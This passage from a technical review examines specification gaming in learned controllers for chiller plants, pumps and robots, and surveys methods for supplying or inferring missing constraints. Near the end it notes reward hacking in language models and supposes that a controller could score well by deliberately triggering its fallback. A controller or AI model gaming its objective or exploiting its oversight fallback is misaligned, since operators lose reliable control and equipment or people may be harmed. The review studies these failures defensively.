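2. Predict the energy use of each combination, and its effect on 24 constrained sensor readings, with ten neural networks.
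3. Discard every combination that might break one of the 24 limits, leaving a wider margin where the networks disagree.
4. Choose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement between the networks. In 5% of cases, try a promising but uncertain combination instead.

Each test ran for three months, with BCOOLER and Trane's existing controller alternating daily. Luo and colleagues compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand, and left out the first two hours after each handover. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other site, and broke the limits about as often as the existing controller. Trane had already tuned that controller for the trial, so the savings over an ordinary plant might be larger.

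This is much better evidence than three days in Darmstadt, because each controller ran on many different days. But the tests covered only two sites, in seasons between hot and cold weather. BCOOLER saved less when the weather was hot and demand was high.

### Writing down the limits of a chiller plant

Luo and colleagues report that the constraints were hard to specify. The building managers could recognise when a situation broke a rule, but they had never had to list all the rules in advance or write them as formulas. One temperature limit involved six other quantities nested inside minimum and maximum functions.

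Omitting a limit can have extreme consequences. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a simulator for industrial cooling systems and includes a practice task with no temperature limit, for which the best policy is to run no chillers.

In most of the mistakes that Luo and colleagues report, the list contained too many limits rather than too few. Sometimes the limits contradicted each other and left BCOOLER with no permitted action, so the existing controller took over. At other times, the researchers noticed the existing controller doing something that BCOOLER's limits prohibited, and Trane agreed to relax them. Superfluous limits aren't necessarily more common than missing ones, but they are easier to notice because they stop BCOOLER or show up when it is compared with the existing controller.

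The researchers also kept some decisions away from the learning algorithm. A chiller could not switch on or off more than once every two hours, the same kind of limit as the cap on motor starts in the pump example. BCOOLER's predictions reached only 15 minutes ahead, so hand-written rules chose how many chillers to run. These restrictions are part of the reason BCOOLER didn't wear out chillers by switching them constantly. BCOOLER also had no control over the order in which the chillers started, which determines how evenly they wear over several weeks.

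BCOOLER saved energy partly by making the cooling towers work harder so that the chillers could work less. This resembles moving water from pump B to pump A. The reward counts only energy, so BCOOLER would incur no penalty for extra wear on the towers' fans unless one of the 83 limits happened to restrict it.

### A sensor that read two degrees low

Luo and colleagues don't report any specification gaming, but one of the improvements they describe comes close. The water supplied to the building had to be no warmer than 45 °F (7.2 °C), as measured by a sensor in the main supply pipe. Each chiller used its own sensor to reach its target temperature. At times, a chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the main sensor, so a chiller set to 45 °F produced water that the main sensor measured as 43 °F. Their controller, BCOOLER, learned to set the chiller to 47 °F. The main sensor then read exactly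 45 °F, and the plant saved energy.

BCOOLER's data and reward would be the same whether the main sensor or the chiller's sensor was right. If the main sensor was right, BCOOLER corrected a fault in the chiller's sensor and removed an unnecessary safety margin. If the chiller's sensor was right, the water was at 47 °F, and BCOOLER was breaking the intended limit while satisfying the measured one.

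Luo and colleagues present the behaviour as a correction but don't establish which sensor was accurate, which a technician with a reliable thermometer could have checked. They show that recalibrating some chiller sensors caused a large jump in their readings, so it is plausible that these sensors had drifted. The risk was low here because water 2 °F too warm might make a building slightly humid, but a controller could treat a pressure sensor on a boiler in the same way.

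Later field results seem scarce. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still uses BCOOLER as its example of reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, and describes the evidence as two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It excludes the cooling of Google's data centres because it requires a public primary source showing that the controller used reinforcement learning and not another kind of predictive control. Luo and colleagues say, though, that BCOOLER's core algorithm is similar to the one in the data centres.

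### Language models in charge of buildings

Researchers have recently begun to connect large language models to building controls. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 peer-reviewed studies from 2023 to March 2026 on heating, ventilation and air conditioning, 32 of them about building energy models. Only four of the 66 reached the pilot stage, and none reported sustained operation. The reviewers considered three studies close to practical use and the other 63 suitable only for research.

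Office-in-the-Loop controlled a real office, using a language model to choose temperature settings from heat maps of the room, sensor readings and feedback from the people working there. Unlike BCOOLER, it lets workers report problems that no sensor measures. Their complaints could reveal a missing limit on comfort, but not a missing limit on compressor life.

No published report appears to describe specification gaming by a language model running a real building or industrial plant. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the review by Neubauer and colleagues found only four pilots and no long-term use. The review also covers only heating and cooling, so it could have missed trials on other industrial equipment. It describes other problems. One fault-diagnosis model reached nearly 100% accuracy on a benchmark for air handling units but needed separate retraining for other equipment,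 and a group of cooperating models gave different recommendations from one run to the next. Neubauer and colleagues conclude that language models are better suited for now to interpreting documents and data than to controlling equipment on their own.

### Why field evidence is thin

Lademann and colleagues point out that most studies of learned controllers for industrial energy systems never go beyond simulation, and they cite only a handful of exceptions. Neubauer and colleagues attribute the slow adoption of advanced control in buildings largely to practical obstacles. Many buildings are decades old and poorly documented, so connecting a new controller can cost more than it saves. Operators are also reluctant to trust a controller they can't interpret or override, and it may be unclear who is liable if something breaks.

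Real plants also produce data slowly. BCOOLER collected only about 300 samples a day. Luo and colleagues made many changes to their algorithm but couldn't measure the effect of any single one, because each comparison would have taken too long and the weather, the equipment and the sensors kept changing. For the same reasons, nobody is likely to repeat the experiment by Pan and colleagues by running a dozen controllers of different sizes on a real chiller plant.

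Engineers usually spend a long time restricting a controller before it runs a real plant. The factory controller had 81 options and a minimum runtime, and BCOOLER had 83 limits and hand-written rules for its chillers. These trials showed no obvious gaming, but that may be due more to the engineers' caution than to the reward itself.

Wear is the hardest omission to detect. Suppose a pump lasts ten years on average with the old controller and eight with the new one. In a three-month trial with 100 pumps, we'd expect about 2.5 failures with the old controller and 3.1 with the new one, a difference far too small to notice. The trials at the two chiller plants and the factory involved only a few machines each.

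BCOOLER's energy savings are credible because both controllers ran the same chillers and towers on alternate days, but this design makes wear even harder to trace. If a fan bearing failed in the third month, the records couldn't show which controller had worn it out. Giving each controller its own machines would solve that problem but make the energy comparison less reliable, since no two machines are identical. A cheaper option is to log starts, reversals and hours at high load for each controller, and have a mechanic estimate the cost of the resulting wear.

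## Trials of methods that supply the missing constraint

If an engineer finds that a controller is wearing out a machine, the most direct fix is to add the missing limit to the controller's specification. For cases where nobody can state the limit, researchers have tried inferring it from how operators run the plant, or correcting the objective by asking people which of two runs they prefer.

### Writing the limit down

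Reinforcement learning researchers usually add a limit by turning the problem into a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a plant by its states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state, and the reward for each step. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with a budget:

$$\max_{\pi} \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i, \quad i = 1, \dots, n.$$

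Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$, $J_{c_i}(\pi)$ is its average amount of cost $i$, and $d_i$ is the limit on that average.

With a single cost, a learning algorithm can enforce the budget by maximising $J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty, and the algorithm adjusts it after each round of training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big).$$

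The penalty rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. The step size $\eta$ determines how fast.

At the two-pump station, suppose pump A may run above 60 cubic metres an hour in at most 5% of hours. Running A at 100 instead of 60 saves 40 dollars an hour, so the controller breaks the limit whenever $\lambda$ is below 40. With $\eta = 10$, each round over the limit adds 9.5 to $\lambda$, which reaches 47.5 after five rounds. The controller then switches to 60, and $\lambda$ falls by 0.5 a round. Once $\lambda$ drops below 40, the controller runs A at 100 for one round, which raises $\lambda$ by 9.5 again. From then on, the controller breaks the limit in one round out of 20, the permitted 5%.

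The average stays within budget, but each breach is as large as before. This is acceptable for harm that accumulates, such as emissions or slow wear, but not for a pump that a single hour at 100 might ruin. In theory, a budget of zero prevents every breach, because a quantity that is never negative can average zero only if it is always zero. Engineers can also remove forbidden actions altogether, as they did when they stopped BCOOLER from switching a chiller more than once every two hours.

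### A cleaning robot that hid the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* tests a fixed penalty on a simulated robot. The robot moves on a grid of 25 cells, four of which are dirty. It can carry dirt to a bin, one unit at a time, or cover it with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, so covering dirt scores the same as removing it. The intended objective counts only deliveries to the bin.

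One agent trained for 500 episodes on the sensor's score alone. Another trained for 800 episodes with a penalty of 2 each time it covered dirt or ended an episode still carrying some. Covering a cell raises the sensor's score by 1, so with the penalty, covering dirt reduced the agent's reward overall.

| | Sensor score only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor score (maximum 24) | 23 | 23 |
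| Units delivered (of 4) | 0 | 2 |
| Times it covered dirt | 2 | 0 |

Unlike the unpenalised agent, the penalised agent also learned from 20 recorded runs of a hand-written policy that cleaned without hiding dirt, which supplied half of each training batch. In an earlier version of the method, new experience overwrote the recordings, and the agent's performance on the intended objective fell back towards that of the unpenalised agent. The penalty seems to have removed the incentive to hide dirt, and the recordings seem to have helped the agent discover how to clean.

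The study also proves a stronger guarantee that holds for this world. Every unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view ends up in the bin, under a rug or still in the robot's possession, so

$$\text{gain in sensor score} = \text{deliveries} + \text{penalised events}.$$

If the designer stopped each episode after $K$ penalised events, deliveries in any episode could fall at most $K$ short of the gain in score. The study didn't train an agent with such a cap.

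Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. The penalised agent gained 3 points from two deliveries and one penalised event. Since it covered nothing, it must have ended the run holding a unit of dirt, although according to the discussion it abandoned none. The other agent's score of 23 means that three cells no longer looked dirty, but the tally accounts for only two.

Even with clean figures, a gridworld could show little about a real plant. Both agents trained and ran on a single layout. More importantly, the designer had built the loophole into the gridworld and so could penalise exactly the right actions. An engineer at a real plant would have to know about the loophole and be able to measure its use. Counting motor starts is easy, but measuring damage inside a bearing is much harder.

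### Inferring limits from what operators avoid

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer missing constraints from actions that would have served the operators' objective but that the operators never took. Their method needs a model of the plant without the missing constraint, the operators' objective, and records of what the operators did.

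It assumes that operators usually choose plans with a high reward but sometimes choose worse ones. Under a set of constraints $C$, a run $\xi$ that respects $C$ has probability

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)},$$

and any other run has probability zero. $R(\xi)$ is the run's reward, and $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over every run that $C$ permits. Adding a constraint removes runs from this sum, which makes the remaining ones more probable. The best explanation of the records is therefore the constraint that rules out the most rewarding behaviour without ruling out anything the operators did.

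To find it, the algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. Predict how the operators would behave under the constraints found so far.
2. Discard every candidate constraint that a recorded run breaks.
3. For each remaining candidate, add up the probability of the predicted runs that would break it.
4. Add the candidate with the highest total, unless it would barely improve the match between the predictions and the records. In that case, stop.

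The method needs a finite list of states and actions, but *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) shows how to approximate a continuous system, such as a pendulum, by a table. For the two pumps, suppose A can run at multiples of 10 from 0 to 100, and each extra dollar on the hourly bill makes a plan about 10% less likely ($R$ is minus a tenth of the bill). Without a limit, the model predicts that operators would run A above 60 about 98% of the time. They never do so in the records, and a limit would explain this very well.

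A limit of 50 fits the records even better than the true limit of 60. If A could safely run at 60, operators who cared about the bill should often have run it there, but they always chose 50. The probability of seeing 50 in any one hour is 63% under a limit of 50 and 23% under a limit of 60. After ten such hours, the records are about 22,000 times more likely under the lower limit. An optimiser that respects the lower limit will run both pumps at 50. This is safe but costs 250 dollars an hour, the same as the operators' plan and 10 dollars more than the best safe plan.

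More records of the same kind would only make the estimate of 50 look more certain. The mistake comes from assuming that the operators were trying to minimise the bill. If they split the flow evenly out of habit, the method infers a limit from that habit, and it would infer the same limit even if pump A were safe at 120.

The choice of candidate constraints can make the result stricter still. Scobee and Sastry warn that if any set of actions can be a candidate, the most likely constraint forbids everything that the operators never did. They avoid this by adding simple constraints one at a time and stopping at a threshold. But if we treat each hour at the pumping station as a separate run and use the threshold of 0.1 from their experiments, the algorithm forbids flows of 30 and 40 through pump A as well as everything above 50. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*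 (2024) describes another option, a penalty on the size of the constraint set.

A single recorded violation causes the opposite error. If an operator once ran pump A at 70 in an emergency, the algorithm would discard the true limit, because that run broke it, and might infer a limit of 70 instead. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that the method can learn a constraint only if every recorded run respects it.

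The method was tested on a simulated grid and on the paths of 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on a floor. On the grid, it missed a ban on one diagonal move because nobody heading for the goal would have made that move anyway. A plant's records can fail to reveal a limit for the same reason, if past prices never made breaking it worthwhile. The method detected the obstacle from the volunteers' paths, but it also treated three patches of clear floor as forbidden.

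### Tests on robots

More recent methods can handle machines with many moving parts. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, infer limits for simulated robots from records of safe expert behaviour. They learn a model of how the robot moves, then alter the expert's actions at random inside that model. If an altered run scores higher than the expert's, they treat this as evidence of a hidden limit, since an optimal expert would have chosen the better run if it were allowed. A neural network then learns to mark such runs as forbidden. The altered runs give the network examples of unsafe behaviour without anyone running the robot unsafely.

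In an easier version of the task, the form of the limit was known and only one number was missing. Two of the robots had to keep their position above −3.0 along one axis. From one expert run per robot, Zhang and colleagues estimated the limit as −2.98 for the first robot and −2.05 for the second, the latter almost a full unit too strict. An earlier method, ICSDICE, gave −1.23 for the first robot, which was also too strict, and −3.99 for the second, which would have let it go almost a full unit past its limit.

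In the harder version, the form of the limit is also unknown. Across five simulated robots, the new method resulted in 35% to 97% fewer steps that broke the limit than ICSDICE, which had also received 200,000 recorded steps of possibly unsafe behaviour. For a four-legged robot with part of its path blocked, the average fell from 82 violations per 1,000 steps to 15, and the task reward rose slightly. This is a large improvement, but breaking a safety limit in 1.5% of steps would still be unacceptable on many machines.

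The tests also don't show what happens when experts are overcautious, because the experts were simulated controllers that came close to optimal. Zhang and colleagues link the error in the −2.05 estimate to demonstrations that fitted the conditions for optimality less well, which suggests that overcautious demonstrations could cause errors too. At the pumping station, running A at 55 would cost 5 dollars less than the operators' bill, so the method would treat the saving as evidence that this setting breaches a constraint.

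Better demonstrations might help. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) points out that ordinary demonstrations may contain little information about the limits, and generates ones chosen to be informative. It tests this method on simulated vehicles and a real robot arm with seven joints. At the pumping station, this would mean asking the operators to run the pumps as cheaply as they consider safe. If they chose 60, the records would then contain the true limit.

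Operators may also have different aims. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that earlier methods assume a single type of expert whose objective is fully known. Its method groups experts by preference and infers the limits they share, which could suit a plant where one shift minimises the bill and another tries to keep the pumps quiet.

### Correcting the objective from feedback

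Another approach is inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017. It keeps the written objective but treats it as fallible evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. If an engineer wrote "minimise the bill" while thinking of flows around 50, the objective gives little evidence of what they want at flows of 100, so a cautious controller could avoid such flows. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that this approach assumes the written objective already leads to nearly optimal behaviour, which isn't true of the flawed proxies they study.

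Their own method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, adds a learned correction $g$ to the written reward:

$$\hat{r} = r_{\text{proxy}} + g.$$

The method first trains a policy on the written reward. It then generates runs from this policy and from a reference policy, such as the operators' practice, and someone judges which run in each pair is better. A neural network learns a correction to the reward that makes the scores agree with these judgments. The method then retrains the policy on the corrected reward and repeats the cycle.

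Many corrections would fit the same judgments, so the method is biased towards small ones. Where the written reward already ranked a pair of runs correctly, it is designed to leave both scores alone. Where the ranking was wrong, it is designed to lower the worse run's score rather than raise the better one's. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed these biases, the corrected reward overvalued whatever the reference policy did. In one task, the new policy then copied the reference policy and stopped exploring better options.

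At the two-pump station, the controller would first propose running A at 100, and an engineer would prefer the operators' plan. The written objective scores the controller's plan 50 dollars higher, so the correction must lower that plan's score by more than 50. In the simplest case, each correction affects only one flow, so the controller proposes 90, 80 and 70 in the following rounds, and the engineer rejects each one. The controller then proposes 60, which the engineer prefers to the operators' plan because it is cheaper and still safe. Unlike constraint inference from the same operators' records, this procedure finds the 240-dollar plan, but only if the engineer recognises that 70 is too high.

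Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the traffic, insulin and epidemic tasks and on a small gridworld where a robot is supposed to water tomatoes but can reach a sprinkler that makes them all look watered. The table shows how many pairs each round of repair required and how long a person would need at one minute per pair.

| Task | Comparisons per round | Time at one minute each | Result against other ways of learning from preferences |
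|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato gridworld | 361 | 6 hours | Better |
| Traffic | 361 | 6 hours | Similar to the best |
| Insulin | 1,521 | 25 hours | Better |
| Epidemic | 6,241 | 104 hours | Better |

"Better" means that the method significantly outperformed every alternative in at least one round, over nine independent runs. No alternative significantly outperformed it in any task after feedback began. Its policies also beat the reference policy in all four tasks. A randomly initialised reference policy worked nearly as well as a sensible one.

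One alternative method learned a reward from scratch. After about 1,800 comparisons in the tomato gridworld, it rewarded the robot for standing in a cell with a tomato, so the robot circled a single plant instead of watering the rest. Learning an objective from feedback can therefore create a new loophole.

Reward repair didn't reach near-optimal performance in the gridworld when the starting reward was random, so it needs a written objective that is at least partly right. It also did worse when the judgments were noisy enough that a pair the judge would normally rank correctly 90% of the time was ranked correctly only 75% of the time.

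The method can also stop too early. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct a small example where the corrected policy beats the reference policy but isn't the best available. The written reward already matches the next judgment, so the method makes no further correction and never reaches the best option. Their theory guarantees only that, under strict assumptions including error-free judgments, a policy that has stopped changing is at least as good as the reference policy.

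The biggest difference between these tests and a real plant is that no people took part. A computer generated the judgments from the intended objective, with some random errors, because collecting so many from experts would have cost too much. The judgments therefore reflected every relevant harm. An engineer comparing two runs of a pumping station would see the flows and the bill, but not the wear on the motor unless the simulator included it.

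### What each method requires

| Method | What it needs | Hourly cost at the two-pump station | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the limit down | Someone who knows the limit | $240 | Nobody thinks of it |
| Constraint inference | Records that the limit has shaped | $250 | Habits become limits, or one slip hides the true limit |
| Reward repair | Someone who recognises a breach when shown one | $240 after several rounds | The harm isn't visible in the run |

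It is often easier to recognise a breached limit than to list every limit in advance, as the building managers who worked on BCOOLER and the physicists at TCV found. Engineers could use reward repair to collect objections like the physicists' in a simulator, before the controller runs on the machine, provided that the simulator shows the coil currents.

Constraint inference could also help engineers write a better list of constraints. Instead of imposing the inferred limit of 50 on pump A, an engineer could ask the operators why they never exceed it. They might answer that the real limit is 60, that they just prefer an even split, or that they don't know. Asking takes a few minutes and could save the 10 dollars an hour that the inferred limit would waste.

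Constraint inference tends to forbid too much, which is an advantage when nobody knows about a limit. Older tokamak controllers kept the ohmic coils separate from the shaping coils, so records of their operation would contain no examples of the two being used together. If "mixing the coils" were among the candidate constraints and would have earned a higher reward, constraint inference would probably have forbidden it without any information about mechanical strain. But it would also have ruled out harmless ways of combining the coils.

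## Trials of methods that restrain the optimiser when the missing constraint is unknown

Sometimes nobody can state the missing limit, infer it from operating records, or recognise a breach. An engineer can still restrict how far the optimiser moves from familiar behaviour, how much it relies on its model, or what it controls. These restraints can prevent harm that nobody has thought of, but they also block some good plans.

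### Staying near a reference policy

At the two-pump station, the operators run pump A at 50 cubic metres an hour. If the controller may change A's flow by at most 20, it sets it to 70, and the bill is 230 dollars. The real limit is 60, so the flow exceeds it by 10, compared with 40 without the restriction. A maximum change of 10 would give the best safe plan, but an engineer who doesn't know the limit can't know to choose 10.

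If pump A has the wear cost of $x^2/120$ instead of a sharp limit, running it at 70 has a full cost of 270.83 dollars, the same as the operators' plan of running it at 50. The full cost is lower at any setting between 50 and 70, and higher at any setting above 70.

Most plants have too many settings for a single limit on how far the optimiser may move them. *Correlated Proxies*, by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, instead compares how often two policies visit each state and take each action. Under its definition, an optimised policy that earns less true reward than the base policy counts as reward hacking only if the proxy is positively correlated with the true reward under the base policy's behaviour. Without this condition, an objective that is the opposite of what the designer wants would count as a proxy.

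They prove a lower bound on the change in true reward. Let $\pi_0$ be the base policy and $r$ the correlation between the two rewards. Let $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}$ be the rewards' standard deviations under $\pi_0$. For any policy $\pi$,

$$\frac{J_{\text{true}}(\pi) - J_{\text{true}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

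The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far $\pi$ departs from the base policy's mix of states and actions. Suppose the operators run pump A at 40, 50 and 60 equally often, and the true objective includes wear. The correlation between the bill and the full cost is then 0.96. A controller that always picks 60 does so three times as often as the operators, so $\chi^2$ is $3 - 1 = 2$. The theorem guarantees that the full cost falls by at least 1.23 dollars an hour, and the actual fall is 1.39 dollars an hour.

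The theorem guarantees nothing for a flow that the operators never used, because $\chi^2$ is then infinite. If they always ran pump A at 50, the theorem wouldn't support any change to that flow. An engineer also can't calculate $r$ without the true objective, so the strength of the restraint is partly a guess.

### Comparing states instead of actions

It is easier to compare the actions that two policies would take in the same state, and developers of language models commonly do this. Laidlaw and colleagues use the insulin simulator to show why this can fail. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step looks similar if you compare doses. But the small differences accumulate and move the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range, which a comparison of glucose levels reveals.

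The algorithm trains a second neural network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from those of the base policy. It then subtracts a penalty from the proxy reward wherever the new policy's behaviour looks unlike the base policy's. The table shows the median intended reward over five training runs for the chi-squared version of each penalty.

| Task | Base policy | Penalty on different actions | Penalty on unfamiliar states and actions | Trained on the intended reward |
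|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Both restraints prevented most of the harm seen without a penalty, when the policies did far worse than the base policy on all three tasks. The penalty on unfamiliar states and actions also kept 84% of the possible improvement over the base policy in the traffic task and 86% in the insulin task, but only 11% in the epidemic task, where the best policy is presumably very different from existing practice.

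These results somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice because they use the best penalty strength for each method, which an engineer couldn't identify without measuring the intended reward. Laidlaw and colleagues found that their preferred penalty worked over a fairly wide range of strengths. But a variant that compared only states, with a different measure of divergence, had a standard deviation of 22,600 points in traffic despite a good median, so at least one of its five runs must have performed very badly.

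*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a language model closer to a reference during initial training can increase reward hacking when training continues online.

### Distrusting the model where data are thin

A reference policy limits unfamiliar behaviour even where the model is accurate. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, instead penalise behaviour whose results the model can't predict well. Their method learns a model from past records, then trains a policy inside it with the reward

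$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a).$$

Here $u(s,a)$ is the estimated model error for action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If $u$ is never smaller than the real error and $\lambda$ is large enough, a policy will score at least as well in reality as it does in the model after the penalty.

This guarantee can require a penalty so large that the optimiser rejects much better options. The machine described earlier earns 1 point per step and has a 1% chance of breaking down, which its model ignores. With a discount factor of 0.99, the theory gives $\lambda = 99$ and subtracts $99 \times 0.01 = 0.99$ points from each step. The total penalised score is 1, although the machine would really earn 50.3. An optimiser would therefore prefer a perfectly predictable machine that earns 0.1 points per step, or 10 in total.

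In practice nobody knows the real error. Yu and colleagues train several networks, set $u$ to the largest standard deviation that any of them predicts, and choose $\lambda$ by hand. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee.

The method was tested on 12 combinations of simulated robots and data sets, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The penalty raised the average score in 11 of the 12, though some differences were small compared with the variation between runs. In the remaining case, a hopping robot with partly expert data, the score was 23.7 with the penalty, 56.0 without it, and 111.9 for a policy that simply imitated the recorded behaviour.

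The penalty still allowed new behaviour. The method used records of a simulated robot running to learn to make it jump, and earned a return of 4,017. The best recorded run would have earned 1,809 on the jumping task, and a policy trained without the penalty earned 2,971.

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, tested a similar penalty on ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. They trained five networks to predict the robot's movement and used the disagreement between them as $u$. The policies worked well with $\lambda$ at 1. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or less, they earned high rewards in the model, but outside it the robot often collided with things or failed to walk. With $\lambda$ at 2 or more, the robot mostly stood still.

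Li and colleagues also trained a policy on data from the physical robot and published a video of it walking. But the useful range of $\lambda$ was narrow, and they found it by testing policies outside the model. A plant operator might have to risk the same failures to find a suitable value.

### When the error estimate misleads

In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) checked the error estimate in the robot study's published software. The estimate identified the worse predictions well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps, where 1 is perfect. But the estimated errors were much too small. Only 4.6% of actual errors fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate.

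The five networks share most of their parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The software also starts each network's next step from their average prediction, which prevents their disagreements from accumulating. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%.

The factor needed to restore coverage grew from 6.6 after one step to 42 after 368, so no single larger $\lambda$ could correct the underestimate at every step. Singh studied one robot and one data set and didn't train any policies, so the practical effect of the error is unknown. The robot study succeeded with $\lambda = 1$, which suggests that a good ranking may sometimes be enough.

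A penalty can also improve scores for a reason its designers did not intend. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned models in such methods with perfect ones. This reduced the error penalty to zero and should have been ideal, but the methods failed on most of the tasks.

The cause was the short simulated runs that these methods use for training. Some states appear only at the end of a run, so the agent never learns what happens after them. It can then give them values that are far too high, which training spreads to earlier states. Sims and colleagues conclude that the penalties had mainly been suppressing this fault. MOPO's benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that it prevents model exploitation. The ANYmal results are more direct evidence, because policies trained with small penalties did well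 in the model and badly outside it.

Even a perfect error estimate wouldn't reliably protect pump A, because if the model correctly predicts the bill at a flow of 100, there is no error to penalise. The networks might disagree about a flow of 100 if the operators had never used it, which would hold the controller back by accident. But that protection would weaken as soon as the controller tried higher flows and collected data on the bill.

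### Correcting the optimiser from plant measurements

Modifier adaptation, the process-control method that uses measurements to correct the optimiser, doesn't require a good estimate of the model's error in advance. Suppose pump A's motor must not exceed 80 °C. The model predicts a temperature of $20 + 0.6x$ at flow $x$, but the real temperature is $20 + x$. The model therefore allows flows up to 100, although the motor overheats above 60.

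At the operators' flow of 50, the model predicts 50 °C and a thermometer reads 70 °C. The controller adds the missing 20 degrees to its prediction and solves

$$20 + 0.6x + 20 \le 80,$$

which permits a flow of 66.7. There the motor reaches 86.7 °C, so the next correction is 26.7 degrees and the permitted flow falls to 55.6. Further rounds alternate above and below 60 and gradually settle there. If the controller also corrects the slope of the prediction, it finds 60 in one step, because the real relationship in this example is a straight line.

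The method requires some experimentation on the plant. The first correction overheated the motor, and the pump has to run at more than one flow to measure a slope. Moving only halfway to each new target would avoid overheating in this example, but would reach the best plan more slowly when the first target is already right.

An older approach refits the model's parameters after each measurement and optimises again. Del Rio Chanona and colleagues explain that this reaches the plant's best operating point only if some choice of parameters gives the model the same optimum as the plant. Modifier adaptation leaves the parameters alone and corrects the optimisation problem directly. The plant may still need an accurate model for other purposes, such as guiding its lower-level controllers, so *Simultaneous model identification and optimization in presence of model-plant mismatch* (2015) proposes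 correcting the model and the optimisation together.

Without the thermometer and the temperature limit, the controller moves pump A to 100 and predicts a bill of 200 dollars, which the electricity meter confirms. The correction is therefore zero, although the motor is at 120 °C. Installing a thermometer wouldn't help unless someone also added the temperature limit to the problem. If the objective included repair bills, they would reveal the damage, but only after it had happened.

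Taking small steps doesn't solve this either. *On the Equivalence Between the Modifier-Adaptation and Trust-Region Frameworks* (2013) shows that, for problems without constraints, basic modifier adaptation is a simplified trust-region method. Trust-region methods search only near the current plan. They typically widen the search when their predictions prove accurate and narrow it when they don't. At the pumping station, the predicted bill would be right every time, so the controller would widen its search and move past 60.

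### Limiting the controller's authority

An engineer can also restrict the controller by removing an actuator, narrowing its range or limiting how often it may act. These limits hold regardless of the reward or the model. If pump A's software accepts only flows between 30 and 70, the controller cannot set a flow of 100, even if the objective contains an error.

A penalty for leaving the reference policy is less dependable than a hard range because a large enough saving can outweigh it. Suppose the controller's objective includes a notional penalty of $(x-50)^2/40$ dollars an hour. At present prices, the controller sets $x$ to 70. If pump B's price rises from 3 to 4 dollars per cubic metre, it sets $x$ to 90, while a hard range would still stop it at 70. The penalty is better if a large enough saving may justify the missing harm, but a safety limit needs the hard range.

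Removing an actuator is stricter still because, as with the coils on TCV, it also rules out every good use of the actuator.

A fallback controller leaves the learned controller more freedom until something looks wrong. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes one for a local electricity network. The learned controller proposes an action, and the software calculates the controller's uncertainty about it. If the uncertainty reaches a threshold, a conventional optimiser chooses the action instead. Engineers set the threshold from test data so that the fallback covers a chosen share of critical situations.

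This arrangement depends on the fallback respecting the missing limit. The conventional optimiser in that design uses the same network and equipment constraints as the original problem, so it would omit the same limit. Operators' old rules may be safer, because they can respect limits that nobody wrote down. Either kind of fallback also needs a trigger that responds to the harm. A trigger based on the controller's uncertainty can miss an action that slowly wears out a motor, because that uncertainty may be low.

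### Whether a controller could exploit its fallback

No published report from a real plant seems to describe a controller improving its score by triggering its fallback. The possibility is an inference from how the scoring might work, though the *StarCraft II* agents did something similar when they handed their units to the game's software.

Suppose the pumping station fills a tank, and a fallback controller takes over when the water falls too low. If the learned controller's score counts only the cost of electricity used while it is in control, it scores best by pumping nothing. The tank empties, the fallback refills it, and the learned controller's recorded cost is zero. In the factory trial by Lademann and colleagues, letting the heating buffer cool could improve the score in the same way if the score left out the old controller's fuel costs.

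Counting the fallback's costs would remove this incentive, and a fixed penalty for each handover would discourage unnecessary ones. But if the penalty is large, the controller could learn to keep the monitored quantity just inside its range while causing harm elsewhere. A controller that trains without the fallback can't learn either behaviour from experience, though it may still trigger the fallback by accident.

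### Detecting policies that exploit the objective

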